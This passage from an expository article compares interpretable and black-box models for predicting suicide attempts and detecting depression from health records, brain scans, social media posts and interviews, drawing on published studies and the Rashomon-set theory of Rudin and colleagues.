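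The simplest model was a logistic regression from an earlier project. Its developers started with 325 features and used the lasso, a penalty on the size of the weights that sets many of them to zero. About 100 features remained in the version for suicide attempts and about 30 in the version for deaths. Many of these features showed only whether something had happened within a certain period, such as a depression diagnosis in the past three months. Others came from the PHQ-9, including its ninth question, which asks about suicidal thoughts. Only about 16% of specialist visits had a recorded answer to that question.

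Shortreed and colleagues then built about 1,500 more detailed features. For depression, these included the number of diagnoses in the past five years and the months since the first and latest diagnoses. They used these features in a second logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on slightly different samples. The network and the forest can learn combinations of features from the data, whereas a regression uses only the combinations its developers specify. The researchers also averaged the predictions of all three models to make a "full ensemble". They trained all the new models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%.

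### What a gap of 0.01 means for patients

For predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a specialist visit, the simple regression had an AUC of 0.848 and the full ensemble 0.858. Out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one visit that preceded an attempt and one that didn't, the ensemble ranks about ten more pairs correctly than the regression.

The results are easier to judge per million specialist visits, about 6,500 of which precede an attempt. Each model flags roughly the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The number of flags differs slightly between models because the researchers set the thresholds on the training data.

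| Model | AUC | Flags that precede an attempt | False alarms | Average predicted risk in top group | Observed risk in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.848 | 1,040 | 9,000 | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Regression with detailed features | 0.850 | 1,180 | 10,100 | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 1,120 | 9,000 | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 1,120 | 8,800 | 11.6% | 11.3% |
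| Full ensemble | 0.858 | 1,180 | 9,500 | 12.3% | 11.1% |

The ensemble correctly flags about 140 more visits than the simple regression, with about 500 more false alarms. Part of the gain comes from flagging more visits overall. If the simple regression flagged as many, it would probably catch another 30 to 50. The remaining gain is small but real. These figures count visits rather than people, so a patient who came six times in the three months before an attempt counts six times.

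The regression with detailed features catches almost exactly as many as the ensemble but raises about 600 more false alarms. A service willing to compute many more features could therefore get most of the improvement at this threshold without a black-box model.

Both regressions overstated the risk in the top group by roughly half. If a clinician saw a predicted risk of 15%, only about 10% of visits in that group would have preceded an attempt. The black-box models' predictions were much closer to the observed rates. The regressions' error matters more if a service shows clinicians the probability than if it only uses the ranking to decide whom to call. Developers can often correct such an error by adjusting the probabilities to match observed rates, but Shortreed and colleagues applied the simple regression's published weights without doing so.

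Results for deaths were less consistent. The ensemble again had the higher AUC after specialist visits, 0.837 against 0.823. But the 1% of visits ranked riskiest by the simple regression included 15.3% of those that preceded a suicide, compared with 13.6% for the ensemble. About 230 of every million visits preceded a suicide, so the regression caught about 35 of them and the ensemble about 31, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC measures ranking across all patients, so a model can improve it by ranking low-risk patients better without finding more of those at highest risk.

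The gain also varied between groups of patients. For attempts after specialist visits, the ensemble raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.843 for men but only from 0.858 to 0.865 for women. Across racial and ethnic groups, the best model's gain over the simple regression ranged from 0 to 0.011.

The study has two limits as a comparison of interpretable and black-box models. First, its neural networks were tiny, with one or two hidden layers of at most 16 units each, and they received features that experts had already prepared. A large deep model working from the full sequence of events in a record might do better. Second, the regression has about 100 weights, even more than the original REACH VET model, and is just as hard to read. The study shows that a large regression nearly matches an even larger ensemble, but it did not test a six-question score.

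### The same comparison in Swedish registers

*Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit to psychiatric specialty care* (Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues, 2020) used a much wider range of information. The researchers used Swedish registers to link 541,300 psychiatric visits by patients aged 18 to 39 to income, education, criminal convictions and close relatives' illnesses. They trained a penalised logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and a gradient boosting model (the family that includes XGBoost) on 425 features. Averaging the four models' predictions produced an AUC of 0.88 for suicide attempts or suicide deaths within 90 days.

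The differences between the four separate models were "very small", and Chen and colleagues suggest that future researchers could use the regression alone. Shortreed and colleagues cite AUCs from Chen's study of 0.872 for a regression with 100 features and 0.875 for the best ensemble, but elsewhere in their paper they give the gap as 0.006. Neither gap is larger than the one in the American data.

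The extra registers also added little, since the AUC was still 0.86 with only age, sex, diagnoses and prescriptions. A complex model therefore has less to gain from the social and family data than their volume might suggest.

Chen and colleagues also warn against reading the regression's weights as causal effects. Each weight depends on the other features in the model, as in Jenny and colleagues' regression, and here the penalty also shrinks the weights. A positive weight on a diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis raises the risk of suicide.

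### Newer models trained on health records

More recent work is more favourable to black-box models. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested TransformEHR, a deep model that processes the events in a record in order. The data covered 414,043 psychiatric hospitalisations of US veterans, and the task was to predict suicide within 180 days of discharge. TransformEHR had an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.587 for an ensemble of older methods. Without demographic details and features extracted from clinicians' notes, it still led by 0.611 to 0.560, so the notes don't explain the advantage.

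This gap is about five times the one in Shortreed and colleagues' main comparison. It suggests that the order of events holds information that a conventional table of features leaves out. But the weaker ensemble was also a black box, because it combined logistic regression with gradient boosting, a second tree method and support vector machines. Yang and colleagues did not report results for an interpretable model alone.

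Their figures for flagged patients also conflict with their AUC. They report that the 20% of discharges with the highest scores included 91% of the suicides. If so, those suicides had higher scores than the 80% of discharges below the threshold, and the AUC must be at least 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73. They report an AUC of 0.640, so at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the flagging results are unsafe to use for planning.

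*Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) condensed each patient's record into a set of learned numbers and used them to predict suicide attempts over one year. Its models matched an existing clinical model at one American institution and outperformed it at another.

The strongest evidence for black-box models comes from *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026). They studied 755,322 visits in one Massachusetts health system, 1,141 of which preceded a suicide attempt within 90 days. They also tested regression weights published by the network behind Shortreed and colleagues' simple regression, and retrained regressions on their own patients.

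| Model | AUC, specialist care | AUC, primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with published weights | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Best retrained regression | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| TabNet, a deep model for tables (best version) | 0.97 | 0.75 |

In specialist care, the two black-box models, XGBoost and TabNet, beat the best regression by a wide margin. One version of TabNet flagged 91% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. The regression with the highest AUC flagged 88% of the visits that preceded an attempt, but wrongly flagged 11% of the others. In primary care, XGBoost beat the regression by a smaller margin, and TabNet ranked patients no better than the regression did.

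The specialist results may be inflated, however. Josselyn and colleagues appear to have split the data by visit, whereas Shortreed and Chen kept all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split. If a patient came every week in the two months before an attempt, splitting by visit would put some of those visits in the training data and others, with almost identical features, in the test data. A flexible model could then learn to recognise that patient instead of learning what precedes an attempt. A regression is less able to memorise individuals, so the error would favour the black-box models.

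One sign of this is that XGBoost was right 99% of the time when it flagged a specialist visit, although a suicide attempt followed only 0.16% of visits. Splitting the data again by patient, so that no patient's visits appear in both the training and test sets, would show how much of the model's advantage remains.

The regression with published weights lost accuracy when it was moved to a new health system. The loss was far larger than the gap between the regression and an ensemble in Shortreed and colleagues' study, though retraining recovered much of it. Josselyn and colleagues did not test a black-box model brought in from elsewhere, so their results don't show which kind of model keeps more of its accuracy in a new health system.

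### Tabular foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Tabular foundation models apply this approach to data in rows and columns. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial datasets. A user gives it data on past patients with known outcomes and on new patients, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes without further training. According to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, it outperformed all previous methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

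Psychiatric research often uses tables of that size, so the method could be more useful there than in national registers. The developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists one psychiatric use, in which TabPFN improved accuracy in distinguishing psychotic from non-psychotic major depression.

Evidence from the rest of medicine is mixed. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN on 12 tasks, most of them about cancer, in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. TabPFN beat the best established model on two tasks and lost on ten, usually by less than 0.02 in AUC. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the newer TabPFN-3 with XGBoost. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small tables, such as one on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), but lower on the large intensive-care databases MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759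 against 0.792). In *Machine Learning-Based Multidimensional Health Decline Prediction Framework*, which covers about 21,000 middle-aged and older adults, TabPFN predicted disability slightly better than gradient boosting (AUC 0.802 against 0.786).

The models that came closest to TabPFN, or beat it, were mostly tree ensembles, which are also black boxes, so these studies mainly help with choosing between black-box models. TabPFN-3 can also handle only up to a million training rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026), while Shortreed and colleagues trained their specialist-care models on 10.7 million visits.

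### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's answer

Statisticians were arguing about how much accuracy simple models give up long before these models existed. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who invented random forests and helped develop CART, called this the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and he saw random forests as the way to improve prediction by giving up interpretability.

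Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that Breiman defined simple models too narrowly. He seems to have meant only linear models and CART trees, whereas Rudin also counts generalised additive models and optimised trees, which can predict much better. An accurate small tree may exist even when CART performs poorly.

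Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had made a similar objection when Breiman's paper appeared. On one of his datasets, every model with 27 to 36 features performed equally well, and a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for data with noisy outcomes.

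*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) supports this with loan records from a competition on explaining black-box models. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.801, an eight-layer neural network 0.792 and a random forest 0.757. An interpretable model that adds up a few smaller scores had the highest AUC, 0.806. A single decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, as often as the neural network.

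Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. She accepts that neural networks dominate tasks like recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same correct label. She says they have made no dent in noisy problems "because they can't". That now looks too strong even for lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that foundation models took the top four places at predicting loan defaults, with TabPFN-3 averaging 0.764 against 0.750 for the best conventional model. The gain is about as small as the one in suicide prediction.

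In the psychiatric studies that kept patients separate, the most accurate model for predicting suicide attempts was usually complex, as Breiman argued, but its advantage was small, as Rudin argued.

### From noisy labels to simpler models

Rudin's explanation starts from another of Breiman's ideas, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder. Jenny and colleagues' depression tree is a small example, since a different fourth question would have worked almost as well.

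Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose error on the data is close to the lowest possible:

Rashomon set = all f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ

The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If the best three-question tree misclassifies 20% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every three-question tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

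Semenova and colleagues argue that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when labels are noisy. Noise here includes both recording errors and chance events, such as whether a person finds a new job next month. Both are common in psychiatry. Clinicians often disagree about diagnoses, and hospital codes can't distinguish a suicide attempt from self-harm without suicidal intent.

**Label noise makes errors more variable.** If a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the model's measured error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

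Semenova and colleagues also prove this for noise that affects some groups of patients more than others. Unrecorded suicide attempts are different because they only change positive labels to negative ones. If 1% of visits precede an attempt and half of those attempts go unrecorded, a model that flags nobody will appear wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, so the variance of its errors falls. The first step therefore applies better to disputed diagnoses than to missing events.

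**More variable errors make overfitting more likely.** For models close to the best, Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse the true error can be than the error on the training data:

true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × log(M / δ) + √((2σ² / n) × log(M / δ))

Here n is the number of patients, M the number of models whose true error is close to the best, σ² the largest variance of their errors, and δ the chance that the limit fails. With a million such models and a δ of 5%, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points for 1,000 patients, but only from about 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points for 10 million.

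The same thing happens in small psychiatric samples. Jenny and colleagues' regression, fitted to 50 cases, lost sensitivity on the second survey and did worse than a count of yes answers. Overfitting almost disappears in large registers. As Chen and colleagues added training data, the AUCs on training and validation patients converged at 0.88, a sign that the ensemble was not overfitting.

**Analysts respond to overfitting by choosing simpler models.** Semenova and colleagues added noise to the labels in four real datasets and chose the depth of a CART tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-back parts of the data. The best tree became shallower as the noise increased.

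This appears in psychiatric data mainly where outcomes are scarce. Suicide deaths are much rarer than attempts, and the lasso kept about 30 features for deaths but about 100 for attempts. For deaths, the smaller regression also had a higher AUC than either the regression with detailed features or the random forest. For attempts in large datasets, an analyst choosing by test results would keep the ensemble. Chen and colleagues concluded that better predictions would probably need more informative features and a more flexible model, which is the opposite of what this step implies.

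**Simpler classes of models contain a larger share of good models.** With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 possible trees with one question, counting each way of labelling the two leaves. Adding a question to each branch raises the number to 16,000 if questions can repeat. The number of good trees usually grows too, but more slowly than the number of bad ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 datasets, using trees or linear models.

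The conclusion also requires that every complex model have a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions. If so, a large and varied set of good models will include some simple ones. Josselyn and colleagues' results suggest that the set can be varied in psychiatry. Their XGBoost and TabNet models for specialist care had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97 but shared only two of their ten most important features, as ranked by a post hoc method. Chen and colleagues found much more overlap between their models. Neither result shows that a simple model makes nearly the same predictions as the complex ones.

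The theory explains the results from small psychiatric datasets fairly well. In the large datasets, regressions came close to ensembles even though overfitting was not a problem. The main reason is probably that experts had already turned years of records into counts and time windows related to suicide risk. Adding up the evidence from these features may then capture nearly all the information they contain. Shortreed and colleagues credit this preparation for much of their models' strong performance, including that of the simple regression.

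### What the theory does not guarantee

The proofs define error as the share of patients a model misclassifies, which is a poor measure for rare outcomes. A model that never flags anyone is wrong about only 0.65% of specialist visits, so with a tolerance of one percentage point it belongs to the Rashomon set, however good the best model is. This model is simple, but it is useless for finding patients at risk. A service looking for suicide risk needs a model that ranks patients well, and Semenova and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to extend their results to some other measures of error.

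A simpler model can still be too large to fit on a card, as when a regression with 100 features replaces an ensemble with 1,500. The argument also applies only to models that receive the same information. If a deep model can use the order of events and a regression gets only yearly counts, a large Rashomon set among the regressions doesn't recover the information missing from the counts.

Two models with the same overall accuracy can also flag different patients. One may flag a patient because of a recent overdose, while the other instead flags someone with several emergency visits. A service that replaces a black-box model with an equally accurate regression may therefore change who gets a call, even if the number of correct flags stays the same.

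Rudin and colleagues recommend that developers test the theory by first training black-box models to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods such as sparse additive models, optimised trees and scoring systems. The suicide studies by Shortreed, Chen and Josselyn did only part of this, because they compared black boxes with logistic regressions but no other interpretable models.

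## Do black-box models predict better from speech, text and brain scans?

The suicide models in the last section used tables whose columns experts had already chosen, such as the number of depression diagnoses in the past five years. The models only had to weight those columns. Recorded interviews, social media posts and brain scans have no ready-made columns. A deep model can learn features from such data, whereas an interpretable model needs someone to define them first, so there is more reason to expect black-box models to predict better here than with tables.

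### How a deep model builds its own features

A decision tree splits patients by whether a feature is above or below a cut-off, which only makes sense if the feature means the same thing for every patient. The fifth word of one patient's answer has nothing to do with the fifth word of another's. A second of recorded speech often consists of 16,000 numbers, and the 8,000th might fall in the middle of a vowel for one speaker and in a pause for another. Brain scans are a little easier, because software can align them so that each voxel, a small cube of the image, covers roughly the same part of every brain. A tree could then use voxels as features, but there are tens of thousands to choose from, and few are informative alone. To get a useful tree, someone has to turn the raw data into inputs such as the volume of a brain region or the number of negative words.

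Deep models learn this step from examples. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic unit of these models, the artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. If a neuron with weights of −1 and +1 takes in two neighbouring pixels at a time, then along a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 it produces 0, 0.7 and 0, where the 0.7 marks an edge.

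A convolutional network moves many small filters across an image, and later layers combine their outputs. According to *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020), when a network processes a photograph of a room, early layers respond to edges and circles, later layers to pieces of furniture, and the highest layers to the whole scene as a kitchen.

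A neural network learns its weights, which usually start out random, from labelled examples. The network makes a prediction for an example, and the training algorithm calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this over many examples. This produces filters for whatever features help to reduce the error, which can include the make of the scanner as well as edges.

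Text models build features in a similar way. Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023), in *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, used MentalRoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on mental health posts from the discussion site Reddit. The transformer represents each word as a list of 768 numbers and updates the list in each of 12 layers. A mechanism called attention calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in some of that word's numbers. The word "down" therefore ends up with different numbers in "I feel down" and "I sat down". The model then condenses the post into 768 numbers, and a last step much like logistic regression turns them into a probability. A reader could print the weights of that last step, but the 768 features they apply to have no labels to show what each one measures.

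*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of depression from interviews. One large pretrained network processes the sound of each utterance, another processes the words, and a third part uses 24 measures of the conversation's timing. Each part produces its own probability, and the system combines the three in a weighted average.

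### What word counts miss in a patient's answers

The simplest way to use text in a decision tree or regression is to count words, such as how often a patient says "I" or uses a word from a list of negative terms. An interview excerpt in Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), *DAIC-WOZ*, shows how much information word counts lose.

The participant was diagnosed with depression at about age ten, after missing a lot of school because "i didn't wanna go". They saw a therapist first, then a psychologist, then a psychiatrist. They gave up therapy as a teenager because "i didn't feel it was helping me at all". When asked about disturbing thoughts, they answered, "no i wouldn't say disturbing no".

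A word count of that last answer gives two uses of "no" and one of "disturbing". If "disturbing" is on the list of negative terms, the answer counts as a sign of distress, even though the participant is denying it. A clinician might also notice that the denial is partial, since someone who "wouldn't say disturbing" may have thoughts they would describe another way.

The participant also says "didn't wanna go" twice, once about avoiding school as a child and once about not wanting therapy, and both add the same amount to the count. The counts also omit the order of events, so three words for mental health professionals could mean that a child's problems kept needing more specialised help, or that somebody listed three professions. Nearly everything in the excerpt happened years ago, while a screening model is supposed to detect current depression.

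A developer could define features such as "denies disturbing thoughts" or "stopped treatment because it didn't help", but would have to think of them in advance. A transformer can represent these meanings without those predefined features, because the numbers it computes for each word depend on the surrounding words. Training doesn't guarantee that it will, because the weights are adjusted only to reduce prediction error.

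### Brain scans

Schulz and colleagues tested whether brain images contain the kind of patterns that help deep models do well on ordinary images. They compared linear models, deep networks and kernel methods, which add preset non-linear combinations of the inputs. On handwritten digits, logistic regression identified 91% correctly, a kernel method 97% and a convolutional network 99%. The researchers then used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to sort people into ten groups by age and sex. The three kinds of model performed almost equally well on this task, even when trained on thousands of people.

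One possible reason is that a convolutional filter treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. That suits photographs, where an object can appear anywhere, but in a brain scan the location of a pattern often matters. Schulz and colleagues also found that accuracy was still rising as the samples approached 10,000 people, so they could not rule out that deep models would outperform the others with more data.

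Psychiatric researchers had much smaller samples and often reported much better results. Many early studies claimed to distinguish depressed from healthy people with an accuracy of 80% or more. In a 2018 competition with scans from 2,240 people, 49 teams managed only 60% to 65%. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used the same data to find out why. Their own linear model was right 61% of the time in a balanced sample of 1,868 people. They then tested one trained model on many small groups drawn at random:

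| People in the test | Range of accuracy | Chance of 70% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% to 95% | 30% |
| 100 | 51% to 79% | 13% |

A model with a true accuracy of 61% gets about 12 out of 20 people right on average, so it can reach 70% by getting two more right by chance. Chance lowers accuracy just as often, but researchers and journals are less likely to publish those results. When Flint and colleagues tested the models on 300 people, small training sets did not inflate accuracy, which indicates that small test sets cause the inflation.

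Leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training, can also inflate accuracy in larger studies. Quaak and colleagues' review includes a deep model that identified autism with 94% accuracy in 1,054 people. Other deep models tested on more than 400 people from the same database reached 64% to 74%. The 94% model used 1,000 of the 6,670 connections between brain regions, and Quaak and colleagues could not tell whether its developers had selected them using the training data alone. If the selection also used the test participants' diagnoses, that leakage could have inflated the model's accuracy.

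In the autism studies that compared methods, the deep model usually beat the older one by about three to seven percentage points. But those researchers were mostly testing their own new models, and the two largest studies of depression found no such advantage. In *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023) applied support vector machines and a deep graph network to functional MRI scans of 2,338 and 1,039 people from two international consortia. Average accuracy was 61%, with little difference between simple and deep models. It fell to between 53% and 56% when the researchers trained a model on one consortium's scans and tested it on the other's. The same methods identified people's sex with 73% to 81% accuracy, so the scans contained information the models could use, but little of it was about depression.

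*A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough search. The researchers trained 4 million models on several types of brain scan and a genetic risk score from 1,801 people. Average accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, and combining the types of scan did not improve accuracy.

Researchers have since pretrained much larger models on tens of thousands of scans. On four diagnostic datasets, including ones for autism and ADHD, functional MRI foundation models still did not reliably beat a simple baseline based on correlations between brain regions, according to *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025).

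The clearest recent comparison uses structural brain scans. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza et al., 2026) compared a logistic regression using 178 measurements of brain regions with convolutional networks and pretrained transformers. The regression diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy about as well as the other models did. These are neurological disorders, and Alzheimer's visibly shrinks parts of the brain, so the result doesn't show whether the regression would do as well on depression.

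With 62,890 people in the training data, pretrained transformers estimated age from brain scans more accurately than a linear model. The best transformer was wrong by 2.5 years on average in people from UK Biobank, and the linear model did one to two years worse than the pretrained transformers. This partly answers the question that Schulz and colleagues left open, by showing that brain scans contain patterns a linear model misses. But data alone weren't enough to find them, because a convolutional network trained on the same people did worse than the linear model. The best transformer had also learned to outline 39 named brain regions during pretraining, so it too relied on human knowledge of anatomy. No psychiatric study above had more than a few thousand people.

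A recent result from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, looks far better. The foundation model *B[FM]²* (2026) separated people with major depression from healthy controls without error on a standard dataset. EEG may carry information that MRI doesn't, but a perfect score is suspicious. If a few of the recorded diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect detector of depression would appear to make mistakes. Testing the model on recordings from a second hospital would show whether it had learned to detect depression or some other difference between the two groups.

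### Social media posts

The evidence for deep models is stronger for text. Kerz and colleagues compared MentalRoBERTa with networks that received 498 readable features, including sentence length, vocabulary variety and counts of emotional words. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. Because cases and controls were about equally common, random guessing would score about 50.

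| Condition | Best network with readable features | MentalRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 58.6 | 64.7 |
| Anxiety | 64.8 | 70.5 |
| Bipolar disorder | 64.2 | 71.8 |
| Depression | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Stress | 70.8 | 81.6 |

The transformer led the networks that used 498 readable features by 7.5 points on average. Those networks were also black boxes, so their lower performance comes from using readable features, not from using an interpretable model. A regression with the same features might have done worse, or about as well.

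For four of the conditions, the labels came from Reddit users' statements that they had been diagnosed. Some of those statements may have been untrue, and some controls may have had a disorder they never mentioned. But the dataset prevented two common shortcuts. It excluded posts from mental health forums and posts that mentioned mental illness, so a model couldn't just search for the word "depressed". It also included only one post per person, so a model couldn't score well by recognising people from the training data, as may have happened in Josselyn and colleagues' suicide study.

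For the stress labels, five crowd workers read each post and voted on whether it expressed stress, so the model had to judge a text as ordinary readers would. The transformer gained most on this task, almost 11 points. Its advantage was smaller when the label was a diagnosis that the text might not reveal at all.

Even the better model is far from usable as a screening tool. If it detected depression with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, roughly what Kerz and colleagues found, and screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom were depressed, it would flag 70 people who were depressed and 270 who weren't. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are depressed, would be 21%.

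An interpretable model can score much higher on an easier task. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) used a logistic regression with 13 features, such as sentiment and the rate of words like "I" and "my". The model had an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 score of 89, well above MentalRoBERTa's 70.5 for anxiety. But each post was labeled by the forum it appeared in. "Anxious" posts came from forums such as r/Anxiety, and control posts came from general ones such as r/AskReddit.

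Words related to mental disorders appeared in 72% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the controls. When Utsa masked these words, the F1 score fell by less than one point. Counts of first-person pronouns alone gave a score of 87. Utsa takes this as evidence that the model detects self-focused attention, which psychologists associate with anxiety. It is at least as likely that people write about themselves when they ask a support forum for help and about other things when they ask strangers a question, a difference that masking words doesn't remove.

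Utsa also split the data by author, which is the right way to prevent leakage. But the control posts had no consistent user identifiers, so the split is reliable only for the anxiety posts. As a further check, Utsa compared the features in 35 clinical interviews and found that 9 of 12 differed between groups in the same direction as on Reddit, though the interview groups were based on depression scores, not anxiety.

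### Interviews, and what the interviewer gives away

Most research on clinical speech uses DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews with veterans and members of the public in the Los Angeles area. An animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions, and a hidden person chooses what she says from 191 set phrases. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that leaves out the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts. A model that predicted every label correctly would therefore match the questionnaire results, but not necessarily a clinician's diagnosis.

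Published F1 scores go as high as 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the best models received the words of Ellie, the interviewer, as well as the participant's. When Burdisso and colleagues gave a transformer only Ellie's words, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.72 when it read only the participants' words.

The reason is that Ellie's questions depend on the participant's answers. If someone reports a past diagnosis, the hidden operator asks whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A model can learn that these questions usually indicate depression without using anything the participant said. In the interview quoted above, one model based its decision on only four of Ellie's questions. Burdisso and colleagues could see this because their network assigns a probability of depression to each word, which let them trace the clues to particular questions.

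Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on three sets of interviews. For DAIC-WOZ, they reported results on the 35 interviews used to choose each model's settings and on 47 others held back for a final test:

| Model and text it received | Interviews used to choose settings | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, participant's words | 0.71 | 0.68 |
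| Transformer, interviewer's words | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Word network, participant's words | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Word network, interviewer's words | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The word network's score of 0.85 had been among the best published results for participants' words alone, but it fell to 0.59 in the final test, below the transformer's 0.68. Choosing the best of many settings on 35 people favors settings that scored well by chance, much as small test sets inflated results in brain imaging. On the new interviews, the transformer did best when it read what participants said, which may mean it was using context. But it scored only 0.40 from participants' words in a related set of interviews, so this advantage isn't dependable.

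The third set is the most relevant to clinical practice, because clinicians had diagnosed the participants using DSM-5 criteria. It contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them depressed. A transformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants' own. The word network, which ignores word order, scored 0.93 from the participants' words. That score may be too high, because the researchers again reported the best of several set-ups, this time without a final test. The result also suggests that a model trained on only about a hundred people may learn more from keywords than from context.

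A model could learn from transcription errors if they were more common in one group's recordings. Watawana and colleagues used speech-recognition software to transcribe two of the sets, and in one transcript the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!" while the participant is partway through an answer about coping with emotions. This is almost certainly a software error.

These transformers are small by 2026 standards, and a current LLM may well interpret the participants' answers better. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* that LLMs can perform psychological tasks with few or no labelled examples. That would remove the need for a large training set, but LLMs would still need a large, trustworthy test. An LLM's training data may also include public test data, such as old Reddit posts.

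Few studies so far have compared black-box models fairly with simpler ones. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) reviews 55 studies of depression and classes 17 as using transformers or LLMs and only four as using traditional machine learning. Only one study used voice alone. A convincing test would give an LLM only the patient's words, use patients from a hospital not involved in developing the model, and compare the model's answers with diagnoses from scripted clinical interviews. It would also include people with other disorders, because clinicians rarely have to distinguish depressed patients from perfectly healthy people.

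### Why noisy labels don't settle the question

Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy labels favour simple models, but their argument compares models that use the same features. With raw data, interpretable and black-box models use different features. A short decision tree that splits on individual voxels or sound samples won't become accurate, however unreliable depression diagnoses are.

Errors in recorded diagnoses make a deep model's advantage look smaller. Suppose a deep model correctly identifies whether people are depressed 90% of the time and a word-count model 75% of the time, but a random 20% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. The deep model will match the records in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, and the word-count model in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. The deep model is still ahead, but by 9 points instead of 15.

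A tie between simple and deep models does not show that noise caused the tie. Schulz and colleagues found that the two tied at predicting age and sex, which UK Biobank records almost without error. When Winter and colleagues simulated perfectly reliable measurements, their depression models did not improve significantly. The more likely explanations are that scans contain little information about depression or that the samples are too small to find it.

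Understanding what someone says in clinical speech is similar to Rudin's example of recognising a chair in a photograph, where the label is rarely in doubt. Most listeners would agree that the participant in the interview denied having disturbing thoughts and stopped therapy because it wasn't helping. Deciding whether somebody with that history is depressed today is a noisier task, because clinicians disagree about the answer.

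The case for a deep model is therefore strongest for working out what the patient said and meant, and weaker for making a diagnosis from that. Yu and colleagues already divide the work in a similar way. Software outlines the brain regions, and a regression then weighs 178 named measurements. For text, an LLM could extract the symptoms and a fixed rule could add them up.

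## Can an explanation added afterwards be relied on?

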